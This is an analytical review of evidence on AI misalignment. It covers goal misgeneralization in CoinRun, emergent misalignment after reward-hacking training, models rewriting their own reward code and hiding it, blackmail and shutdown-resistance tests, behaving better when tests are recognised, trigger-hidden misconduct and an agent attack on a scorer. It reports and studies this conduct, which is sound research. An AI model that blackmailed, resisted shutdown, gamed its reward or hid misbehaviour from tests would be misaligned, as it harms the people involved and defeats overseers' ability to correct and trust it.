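Pope's point about goals matters more for the false-analogy objection. The book's argument treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope objects that human brains learn throughout life, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are two separate training runs with different experiences. On this view, it is unsurprising that people like ice cream, because eating it activates reward circuits in their brains and they learn to want more. They did not come to prefer it after training only on ancestral foods.

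Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a system that learns from its own reward, unrelated to human values. The developer would also have to give this inner learning process billions of times more computation than the outer one and leave it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. The fact that this company's cars explode is not evidence that other manufacturers' cars will.

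Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, extended the case in the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, whose author is much more pessimistic. Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes", meaning that gradient descent can act directly on every parameter. Nobody can do this to a human brain, let alone to a species. In a comment on *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares's reply to the essay, Pope says that this kind of optimization gives better control even to someone who doesn't know how the network works inside.

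Soares compares the good behaviour of current models to that of squirrels. Squirrels haven't invented birth control, but nobody would conclude from this that smarter squirrels wouldn't. If today's systems would behave well whether or not they shared our goals, their good behaviour is weak evidence that they do. The trouble is that this reasoning can excuse a theory from almost any test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a reader would expect the book to be filled with evidence and that it isn't. (They run an AI company and write that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they aren't neutral.)

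Soares also thinks the essay confuses a system that knows what people want with one that cares. Pope denies this. He and Belrose meant that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a system would acquire them before it could destroy civilization. Training does differ from evolution here. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, genes could hardly specify a goal as abstract as genetic fitness in a way that worked regardless of upbringing. A language model already has some idea of what people want when developers begin to reward it for helping them.

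But a system won't necessarily adopt something as a goal because it is easy to learn, and the white-box argument also leaves open which goals a system ends up with. Gradient descent changes whatever affects the loss, so it puts no pressure on an unwanted goal that never affects the system's score. People can keep a secret wish for years while their brains go on learning, and a network might do something similar. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes a related objection, that being able to read and alter every parameter doesn't give developers control over what a system thinks about.

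AI training also sometimes has a two-level structure like the one Pope describes. Developers often train a second network to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. That network is a learned stand-in for what people value, much as sweetness is for nourishment, and a system can score well on it in ways that people wouldn't like. The resemblance is loose, because developers can replace a bad reward network within weeks. Still, Pope's standard is too strict, because people could learn very little from history if a comparison were useless whenever the mechanisms differed somewhat.

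Pope is right that the human case is no basis for estimating how often or how badly training will go wrong, since too much of what happened depended on genomes, lifetimes and culture. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent can give a system the wrong goal even when the reward is right.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The classic experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

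The reward was correct throughout, but "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same points on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent scores badly in a new setting because it competently pursues an unintended goal. Their formal definition requires that some goal predict the agent's actions better than a fixed routine with no goal does. They also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of each level, and found that "move right" explained its behaviour better.

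In their other games, agents made different kinds of mistake. One agent, trained with cheese always in the top right corner of a maze, went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another was trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

The game with keys and chests comes closest to the fears about AI. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped the agent score. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. Keys had been valuable only as a means, but the agent had, in effect, come to treat them as an end. If training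 can do this with keys, it might do it with money or computing power, and the result would look like a drive to accumulate that did not come from evolution. However, the agent was a small network in a toy maze, and it only picked up keys that were lying around.

The mistakes were often easy to prevent. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. An agent that always missed those coins would have averaged 9.8 points a level instead of 10, and even that small difference was enough for gradient descent to act on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere. The mistake was harder to prevent in the maze, where the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large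 area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different learning algorithm that continued training on levels where the coin had been moved and learned to pursue it without any further reward information.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

A language model learns from far more varied material than a CoinRun agent does, which might protect it. Researchers have tested this by training models to cheat and then looking for bad behaviour elsewhere. This cheating is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by illegitimate means, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests.

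An early result suggested that the effects of such training spread only a little to new situations. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewarded a model for increasingly serious forms of gaming, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never encountered in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 per cent, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

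Jan Betley and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without telling the user, then asked it about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave seriously objectionable answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct.

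Betley's model copied bad examples and received no reward for cheating. Later that year, Mia Taylor and colleagues came closer to reproducing reward hacking by training models on over a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to score well on a crude grading formula. GPT-4.1 then cheated in new settings, wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and encouraged a user to poison her husband. That content probably came partly from text in the model's earlier training, but nobody had rewarded the model for expressing a desire to rule.

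The most recent of these experiments, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), followed models through training in which some learned to hack their rewards and others never did. Misalignment rose clearly when hacking began, and the runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, but the experiment didn't assign which runs would hack, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that hacking caused the change.

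The same experiment tested a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training present the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misconduct didn't appear, even though the code was the same. How a model generalizes therefore seems to depend on what the context implies about an action as well as on the action itself. Evolution has no equivalent, because there is no way to give a genome context about why it is being selected.

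*Shallow Beliefs* tested a more ambitious remedy, which failed. The model was first trained on invented documents written to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. It expressed this belief when asked directly, maintained it under hostile prompts and in debate, and even described its own hacks more favourably. Yet the belief did not protect it against emergent misalignment. A model's stated beliefs are evidently a poor guide to how further training will change it.

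*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained such a model to write insecure code only after a particular phrase, and it looked normal without the phrase. The ability to inspect and correct a system is one of the main differences between training and evolution, but that ability is less useful if inspection can miss the fault.

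### The comparison without evolution

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the argument without mentioning evolution. Training a complicated system until it scores well doesn't show how it achieves the score, so nobody can confidently predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. The CoinRun agent is a complete example, and the language models that learned to cheat are messier ones. Anyone who accepts those results doesn't need the evolutionary example of sucralose to support the argument.

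The post itself makes a good case for dropping the analogy. Even poor evidence about AI systems should count for more than a comparison with the history of a species, just as battlefield reports are a better guide to the casualties in a particular war than the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. The post retains only the weakest version of the evolutionary argument, that a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that wants another.

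The experiments show that gradient descent can produce unintended goals even with a correct reward, and that something useful as a means can become an end. They don't show that this usually happens, or that the resulting goals are as far from the intended ones as contraception is from reproduction. The CoinRun agent's goal was close to the intended one, and moving the coin in a few training levels would have corrected it. The language models' misbehaviour was more alarming, but it consisted mostly of statements, often in a minority of answers, and it is unclear whether it reflected a persistent goal.

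A narrower version of Soares's worry still applies. Game designers can put coins wherever they like, but developers can't safely give a system real opportunities to take control of a company or a country and then correct it when it does, so they have to use simulations. Soares expects a capable system to be able to tell these from the real thing. If it can, good behaviour might be another rule that the system follows only in training.

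## How language models behave when threatened with shutdown or replacement

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested how language models respond when told they are about to be shut down or replaced. Some models resisted. A model that resists might be protecting itself, trying to finish a task, or continuing the kind of story in which machines resist, and these explanations have very different implications for AI doom.

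### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the card's account of a test in which the model could read a made-up company's emails. The emails implied that an engineer was about to take the model offline and replace it with another, and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

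Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic followed this in June with a study of 16 models from several developers. In the main version, the company in the scenario had also adopted plans that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent.

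Lynch and colleagues then removed parts of the scenario to find what caused the blackmail. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. With neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement, none did. In a companion scenario about leaking confidential documents, a conflict of goals without any threat to the model was enough to make most models leak them at least occasionally.

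Blackmail in the cases without a goal conflict is hard to explain as a way to complete an assigned task, since the replacement would have done the same work. In their written reasoning, some models included statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Others expressed doubt that the new system really shared their priorities, or argued that removing them must be bad for the company because they had been good for it. Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, and suspected a mixture of causes.

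The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so its belief may not have caused the difference. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any good result from a test that a model can recognize.

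The percentages don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Instructing the models not to behave this way made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

### Shutdown partway through a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In the first trials, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

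Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarizes a later Palisade paper, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, that covered thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction about it. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

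Thorstad accepts that these results show some resistance in some current systems, but he thinks they are little evidence that future systems would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm, it was one study of one task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to comply. He adds that clearer instructions could remove the resistance entirely, as researchers at Google DeepMind had found.

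For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and what complying involves | 100% |
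| The same, and that they will wipe it and install a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes the behaviour look worse than it was, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. They then tested o3 and o4-mini with the two clearest sets of instructions, and neither model resisted in 500 runs with each set. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance in that setting is probably below about 0.3 per cent. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6 per cent.

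After the simple warning, Gemini's written reasoning in the failed runs always mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Commenting below the post, one of the researchers compared Gemini's position to that of an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early, and who might reasonably suspect that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

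One reader found this too generous. Suppose a teacher tells pupils to do a maths quiz and to hand over their pens if asked. A pupil who hides a pen has not been confused by the instructions. The objection seems right for the version with the simple warning. A model that fails to follow a plain instruction in 16 per cent of runs is unreliable, whatever the reason. But the failures disappear when the model is told which instruction comes first, so they don't seem to come from a will to live.

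One of Palisade's results appears to show a preference for survival. Models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which Palisade described as "survival behaviour". Gemini complied every time although it was told it would be wiped, but its instructions were also much clearer. Together, these results are compatible with a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. They are also compatible with no preference at all, because telling a model "you will never run again" encourages a dramatic response.

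### Results for models released in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reported the broadest set of shutdown tests so far. The researchers took recordings of AI agents and developers working on programming tasks, cut each off at ten different points, and inserted a request to stop. The six versions of the request ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that an emergency elsewhere required the computing resources. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorized operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or continuing to work as a failure to stop.

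Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the average failure rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with an AI assistant) and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). Rates differed widely between models, for example on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Obeyed a fake request |
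|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The fake requests were messages that the researchers had planted in files the agent read while working. An attacker could do the same, so a well-behaved agent should ignore them. Fable 5, a Claude model, ignored nearly all of them. It also failed to stop for 23 per cent of the genuine requests that it could not check, but for none once a check was available. A system trying to save itself would have no reason to give in when it can confirm that the threat is genuine. Fable 5 seems to have been wary of impostors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. (Some of the improvement may come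 from clearer instructions, because the version with the check also told the agent who its trusted operator was.)

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures, or roughly 180 of 21,000 responses, came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which is little more than a clerical error. The most common stated reason on SWE-chat, at 25.8 per cent, was putting the task first. When one order to stop mentioned that its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

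A wish to keep existing was not among the main categories of reasons the models gave. This evidence is limited because a separate AI model assigned the categories, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason. But the timing of the failures also suggests that the models were inclined to finish their work. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent at the start of the recordings to 6.1 per cent near the end, and claims that the work was nearly done also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent over the same span, mostly because it became less suspicious of the request.

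The most ominous wording didn't reliably produce the most resistance. On SWE-chat, the models failed to comply with 2.7 per cent of the polite requests to stop, which mentioned ending only the task, and 0.4 per cent of the messages in which a human overseer ordered an emergency halt and immediate termination. But on Terminal-Bench, a notice telling the agent to terminate its own instance had the highest rate of non-compliance, at 6.4 per cent.

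Newer models also do much better on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. The company attributes this to better safety training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and document-leaking scenarios on models from several developers. The models refused to leak documents, and where their answers about blackmail were cut off by the length limit, the reasoning up to that point was heading towards a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, since models may have already seen descriptions of these.

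Haiku 4.5's system card gives a further reason for caution. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for a wider set of scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real extreme situation.

Recognizing the tests probably doesn't fully explain the zero scores. A new model that behaved exactly like Claude Opus 4, except that it recognized every test, would still have resorted to blackmail about 6.5 per cent of the time, so training must have changed something else as well. But training may have mainly changed what the model does when it thinks someone is watching. The SWE-chat results are somewhat reassuring, because outside judges found those tests harder to recognize as tests than the ones built from benchmarks,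 and four of the seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped every time.

### Models as storytellers

On the role-play reading, a model that seems to protect itself is continuing a story someone gave it, not pursuing a goal of its own. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry applies this reading to the blackmail test. He thinks nearly every detail of the scenario pointed to blackmail. The emails presented the replacement as a kind of death, with sympathetic colleagues mourning the imminent loss of "our Alex". A system trained to continue text would naturally continue this story with what schemers tend to do in such plots.

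Boudry quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who thinks a model writes like a rogue AI when given a story about one, just as it would write romance if given a romance novel. Krier argues that such behaviour depends heavily on context and isn't a property of the model itself.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models show only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romantic feeling. A moth with eyespots on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving birds, but its genes spread because the deception works. A deployed language model gets no similar benefit from deceiving anyone.

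This shows less than Boudry wants it to. A model's future can depend on how people respond to it, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o because users had become attached to it. And even if Boudry is right that a model has no evolutionary interest in deceiving people, training might have given it a goal that deception would help it achieve. To find out whether it has such a goal, we would have to look at how it behaves across many situations.

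He also writes in Human Progress that today's language models are "completely indifferent" to interruption. That is nearly true of how GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 behave when they can check who is asking them to stop, but Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in more than a tenth of its Terminal-Bench tests even when it could check.

### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan for the first time she signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace set out to continue this work with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. After watching hours of recordings and counting what Nim did, he concluded that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

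Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming is repeating these mistakes. They define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have. All of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they take the risk seriously. They say the research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" and "willing" that the results don't justify.

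Summerfield and colleagues discuss the widely repeated story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the web browser, and that the full transcript isn't public. They also note that most of the people publishing this research belong to a small community that already expects very powerful AI soon, much as the ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk.

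Summerfield and colleagues' criticism about control conditions applies most directly to the shutdown tests. A model told both to solve every problem and to let itself be shut down has conflicting instructions, and it may waver between them. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject. A model instructed to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver just as much, and nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity.

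This is a fair criticism of Palisade's first trials, but some later experiments have largely addressed it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the order of the task and the shutdown while keeping everything else similar, which is the kind of control Summerfield's group wanted. Biyani and colleagues' polite request to stop is also roughly equivalent to the dessert, because it interrupts the task without threatening the model. On SWE-chat, this request produced more resistance than any threatening version.

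Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even in scenes he has never rehearsed. We can't learn from his performance what he wants or how he will behave after the show. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because people can observe an actor when he isn't performing, while a language model is always responding to some prompt. Even the helpful assistant that developers train it to be is arguably another role. Its behavior in the roles in which people give it real work is what matters in practice.

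### Predictions of the three readings

If a model has a persistent goal of surviving, its resistance should continue when the prompt's wording or the model's assigned role changes, and whether or not its task is finished. Resistance should be strongest when the threat is permanent and certain. If the model is role-playing, resistance should depend on dramatic cues and mostly disappear in a mundane setting. If its only goal is to finish its assigned task, as in the means-end argument, it should resist while the work is incomplete and stop once the work is done or its instructions clearly give shutdown priority.

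The maths tests fit the last of these predictions best. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time when the shutdown came after the task, and also when the instructions stated the priorities clearly. A persistent survival goal would be expected to cause resistance after the task as well as during it.

The results of the blackmail study are harder to fit to one explanation. The models that resorted to blackmail without an assigned goal had no task to protect, which leaves survival, role-play or bad reasoning about the company's interests. The melodramatic emails favour role-play. But blackmail was more common when a model believed the situation was real, which counts against role-play, because a model that was only continuing a story should have been at least as ready to blackmail when it recognized the fiction. Boudry could answer that stories about AIs behaving well under test are also familiar,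 and that the model was continuing one of those. That may be correct, but a theory that can explain either result by citing a different story doesn't predict much.

Role-play explains the models' behavior less well in the programming sessions, which contained files, error messages and a request to stop, but no affairs or colleagues facing death. Most models almost always stopped, but Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes continued. Uncertainty about the sender or a tendency to persist with the task explains this better than role-play does.

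Overall, the evidence for a persistent survival goal is weak. The tests count against a strong one in several models, but they can't exclude a mild one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that a model could have a preference for survival that is outweighed by a stronger preference for following instructions. In the coffee robot example, a clear instruction would then act like a large penalty for interfering with shutdown, so the robot would comply even though it still had a reason to resist.

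Readers of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* disagreed about how much that matters. One of the researchers distinguished between a model that resists shutdown because of its current task and one with a drive that it carries from one situation to the next. He found no evidence of such a drive and thought task-related resistance was fairly easy to fix, since people can tell the model what takes priority. A commenter replied that resistance will keep appearing even without a lasting drive if each new copy of a model can work out that staying on would help with its task.

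The commenter is right that instrumental convergence never required a lasting sense of self, so these results can still fit the means-end argument even though they don't meet Boudry's stricter sense of "goal". The researcher is right that the difference matters for safety, because people can change an assigned task much more easily than a trained drive. They disagree about how well instructions will generalize. Naming shutdown as the top priority worked in every run, but both doubted that a general order to respect the user's intentions would have had the same effect. The researcher thought the situation was so odd that the model couldn't tell what the user intended. Specific instructions can't cover every such situation, because nobody can list them all in advance.

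### Whether the explanation changes the harm

An executive blackmailed by a model has the same problem whether the model wanted to survive or was continuing a story. Boudry agrees, and in Human Progress he calls current agents a "hot mess". Their behaviour, he argues, doesn't come from a stable disposition that people could learn to predict, so he advises against giving them unrestricted access to email or bank accounts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda likewise treat shutdown resistance as a real accident risk, in which vague instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

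Why a model resists shutdown hardly matters for a single act, but it matters much more for AI doom, which requires a system or group of systems to take control from people and keep it. A model that plays a villain in one conversation and a patient tutor in the next is unlikely to do that, because its actions don't serve a consistent goal. The explanation also affects the remedy. Developers can remove dramatic cues from an agent's surroundings or state its priorities more clearly, but neither would be enough against a model that had a persistent goal and could hide it selectively.

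This is only partly reassuring, because a story can last a long time if many agents read the same notes and build on one another's messages. An agent that plays a role for a week with real tools could also do lasting damage before it stopped.

### The Hugging Face incident

Laboratory tests put models in invented situations, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the automated scorer rather than stealing the answers. Of the four routes to power-seeking, means-end reasoning fits this best, because the attack was a step towards a passing score, though training may also have led the agents to pursue scores excessively.

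The incident involved no threat of shutdown, but it is some evidence against the view that dangerous behaviour is purely role-play, because the agents were doing an assigned technical task and nobody had given them a story to act out. However, they could have developed one among themselves once they began exchanging messages.

Nobody can tell from one incident how often such things happen, because uneventful runs don't lead to investigations. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and without a comparison group, an observer can't tell from the incident alone whether they would have behaved the same way with tasks they could solve. METR acknowledges that its data lacked some relevant activity, and that the amount of material forced its investigators to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the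 published report, though METR wrote that, except where noted, this had not affected anything important to its conclusions.

Much of the evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to rerun the models in comparable situations and search the training data for similar earlier incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, developers would remove parts of that data, retrain the models, and see whether the behaviour changed.

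## Whether models learn human drives from human text

When Shermer, Pinker, LeCun and Zador made the false-analogy objection between 2015 and 2019, they were thinking of machines that inherit nothing from people. Language models, which learn mostly from human writing, don't fit this description.

A model could learn human drives from writing about people, who have them, or from fiction about machines, whose writers gave them those drives for the sake of the story. If a model learns from stories about HAL 9000 to resist being switched off, then the projection of human drives onto machines that critics complain about will have given a real machine one of those drives.

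### Why predicting text means modelling people

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model processes part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose a story describes a man who has lost his job and just received an eviction notice, and the next word is "desperate". A model that doesn't use these details might give that word a probability of 0.02, for a loss of −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9, while one that does might give it 0.2, for a loss of about 1.6. Gradient descent therefore favours parameters that track what people feel and want, even though developers don't specify this as a goal.

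*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story that a pretrained Claude model completed. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants it himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. It would be hard to finish the story plausibly without some idea of what Linda and David each want and know.

A pretrained model can portray an ambitious character without being ambitious, just as an actor can play a gangster without being one. It will continue a saint's diary as readily as a tyrant's speech. At this stage of training, the model can represent human drives, but they don't belong to any one character.

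### One character out of many

To make a chatbot, developers give the model a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to write lines the developers prefer. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already write, and that the character's traits largely explain how the chatbot behaves. They call this the persona selection model, and acknowledge that others had the idea before them.

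On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Suppose a model starts out treating the assistant as honest with probability 0.99 and malicious with probability 0.01. Suppose also that an honest programmer slips a security flaw into someone's code once in 1,000 tasks, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one example of such a flaw,

odds of malice = (0.01/0.99) × (0.5/0.001) ≈ 5

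which is a probability of about 83 per cent. Malicious people are also more likely to want to hurt or rule others, so the change affects answers that have nothing to do with code. If the user had asked for the flaw, honest and malicious programmers would both have supplied it. The second fraction would then be about 1, and the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in this way, and the explanation also fits Betley's finding that insecure code written for a security class did no wider damage.

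Real training does not match this calculation exactly. Betley's model was trained on thousands of such examples and still answered most questions normally. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that training only updates probabilities in this way.

As evidence, they cite Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to why humans crave sugar, which referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, so the model presumably got the idea from people's writing about AI, in which Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is a common example.

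Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Lu and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in this activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The assistant lies close to helpful, professional human types, and the direction already exists before post-training.

The account is rather hard to refute, though. Marks and colleagues count it as support when a model behaves like a person. When a model wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, they suggest that it can't portray its character properly. Both explanations may be right, but together they leave few observations that would count against the account.

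### Villains inside the network

After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it said that AI should enslave humans. This is the best-known case of narrow training producing something like a wish to dominate. Other kinds of bad training data can also cause misbehavior outside the subject of the training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers in the same subjects had no such effect.

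Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so the model had no malicious text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have activated a representation the model already had.

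To look for one, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic or tone. From 2.1 million features, they picked ten that most strongly controlled the misconduct. They called the strongest the "toxic persona". According to Marks and colleagues, it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misconduct in the badly trained versions.

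Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four smaller models that anyone can download. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Models trained on good advice in the same fields did so at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Strengthening a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, without any training on bad advice, raised the rate to 62 per cent. Strengthening a feature in the older Gemma 2 produced declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

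Vetter and colleagues report that most of the features that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control. These features are probably the nearest thing to a dominance drive that anyone has found inside a language model. But they are only patterns of activity that make a model write like someone who wants to rule, and nobody has shown that they keep a model working towards power over time.

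To find out what kind of text produces these features, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, stories of domination, and a good deal of sarcastic opinion writing. They had to use a public collection as a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers haven't published.

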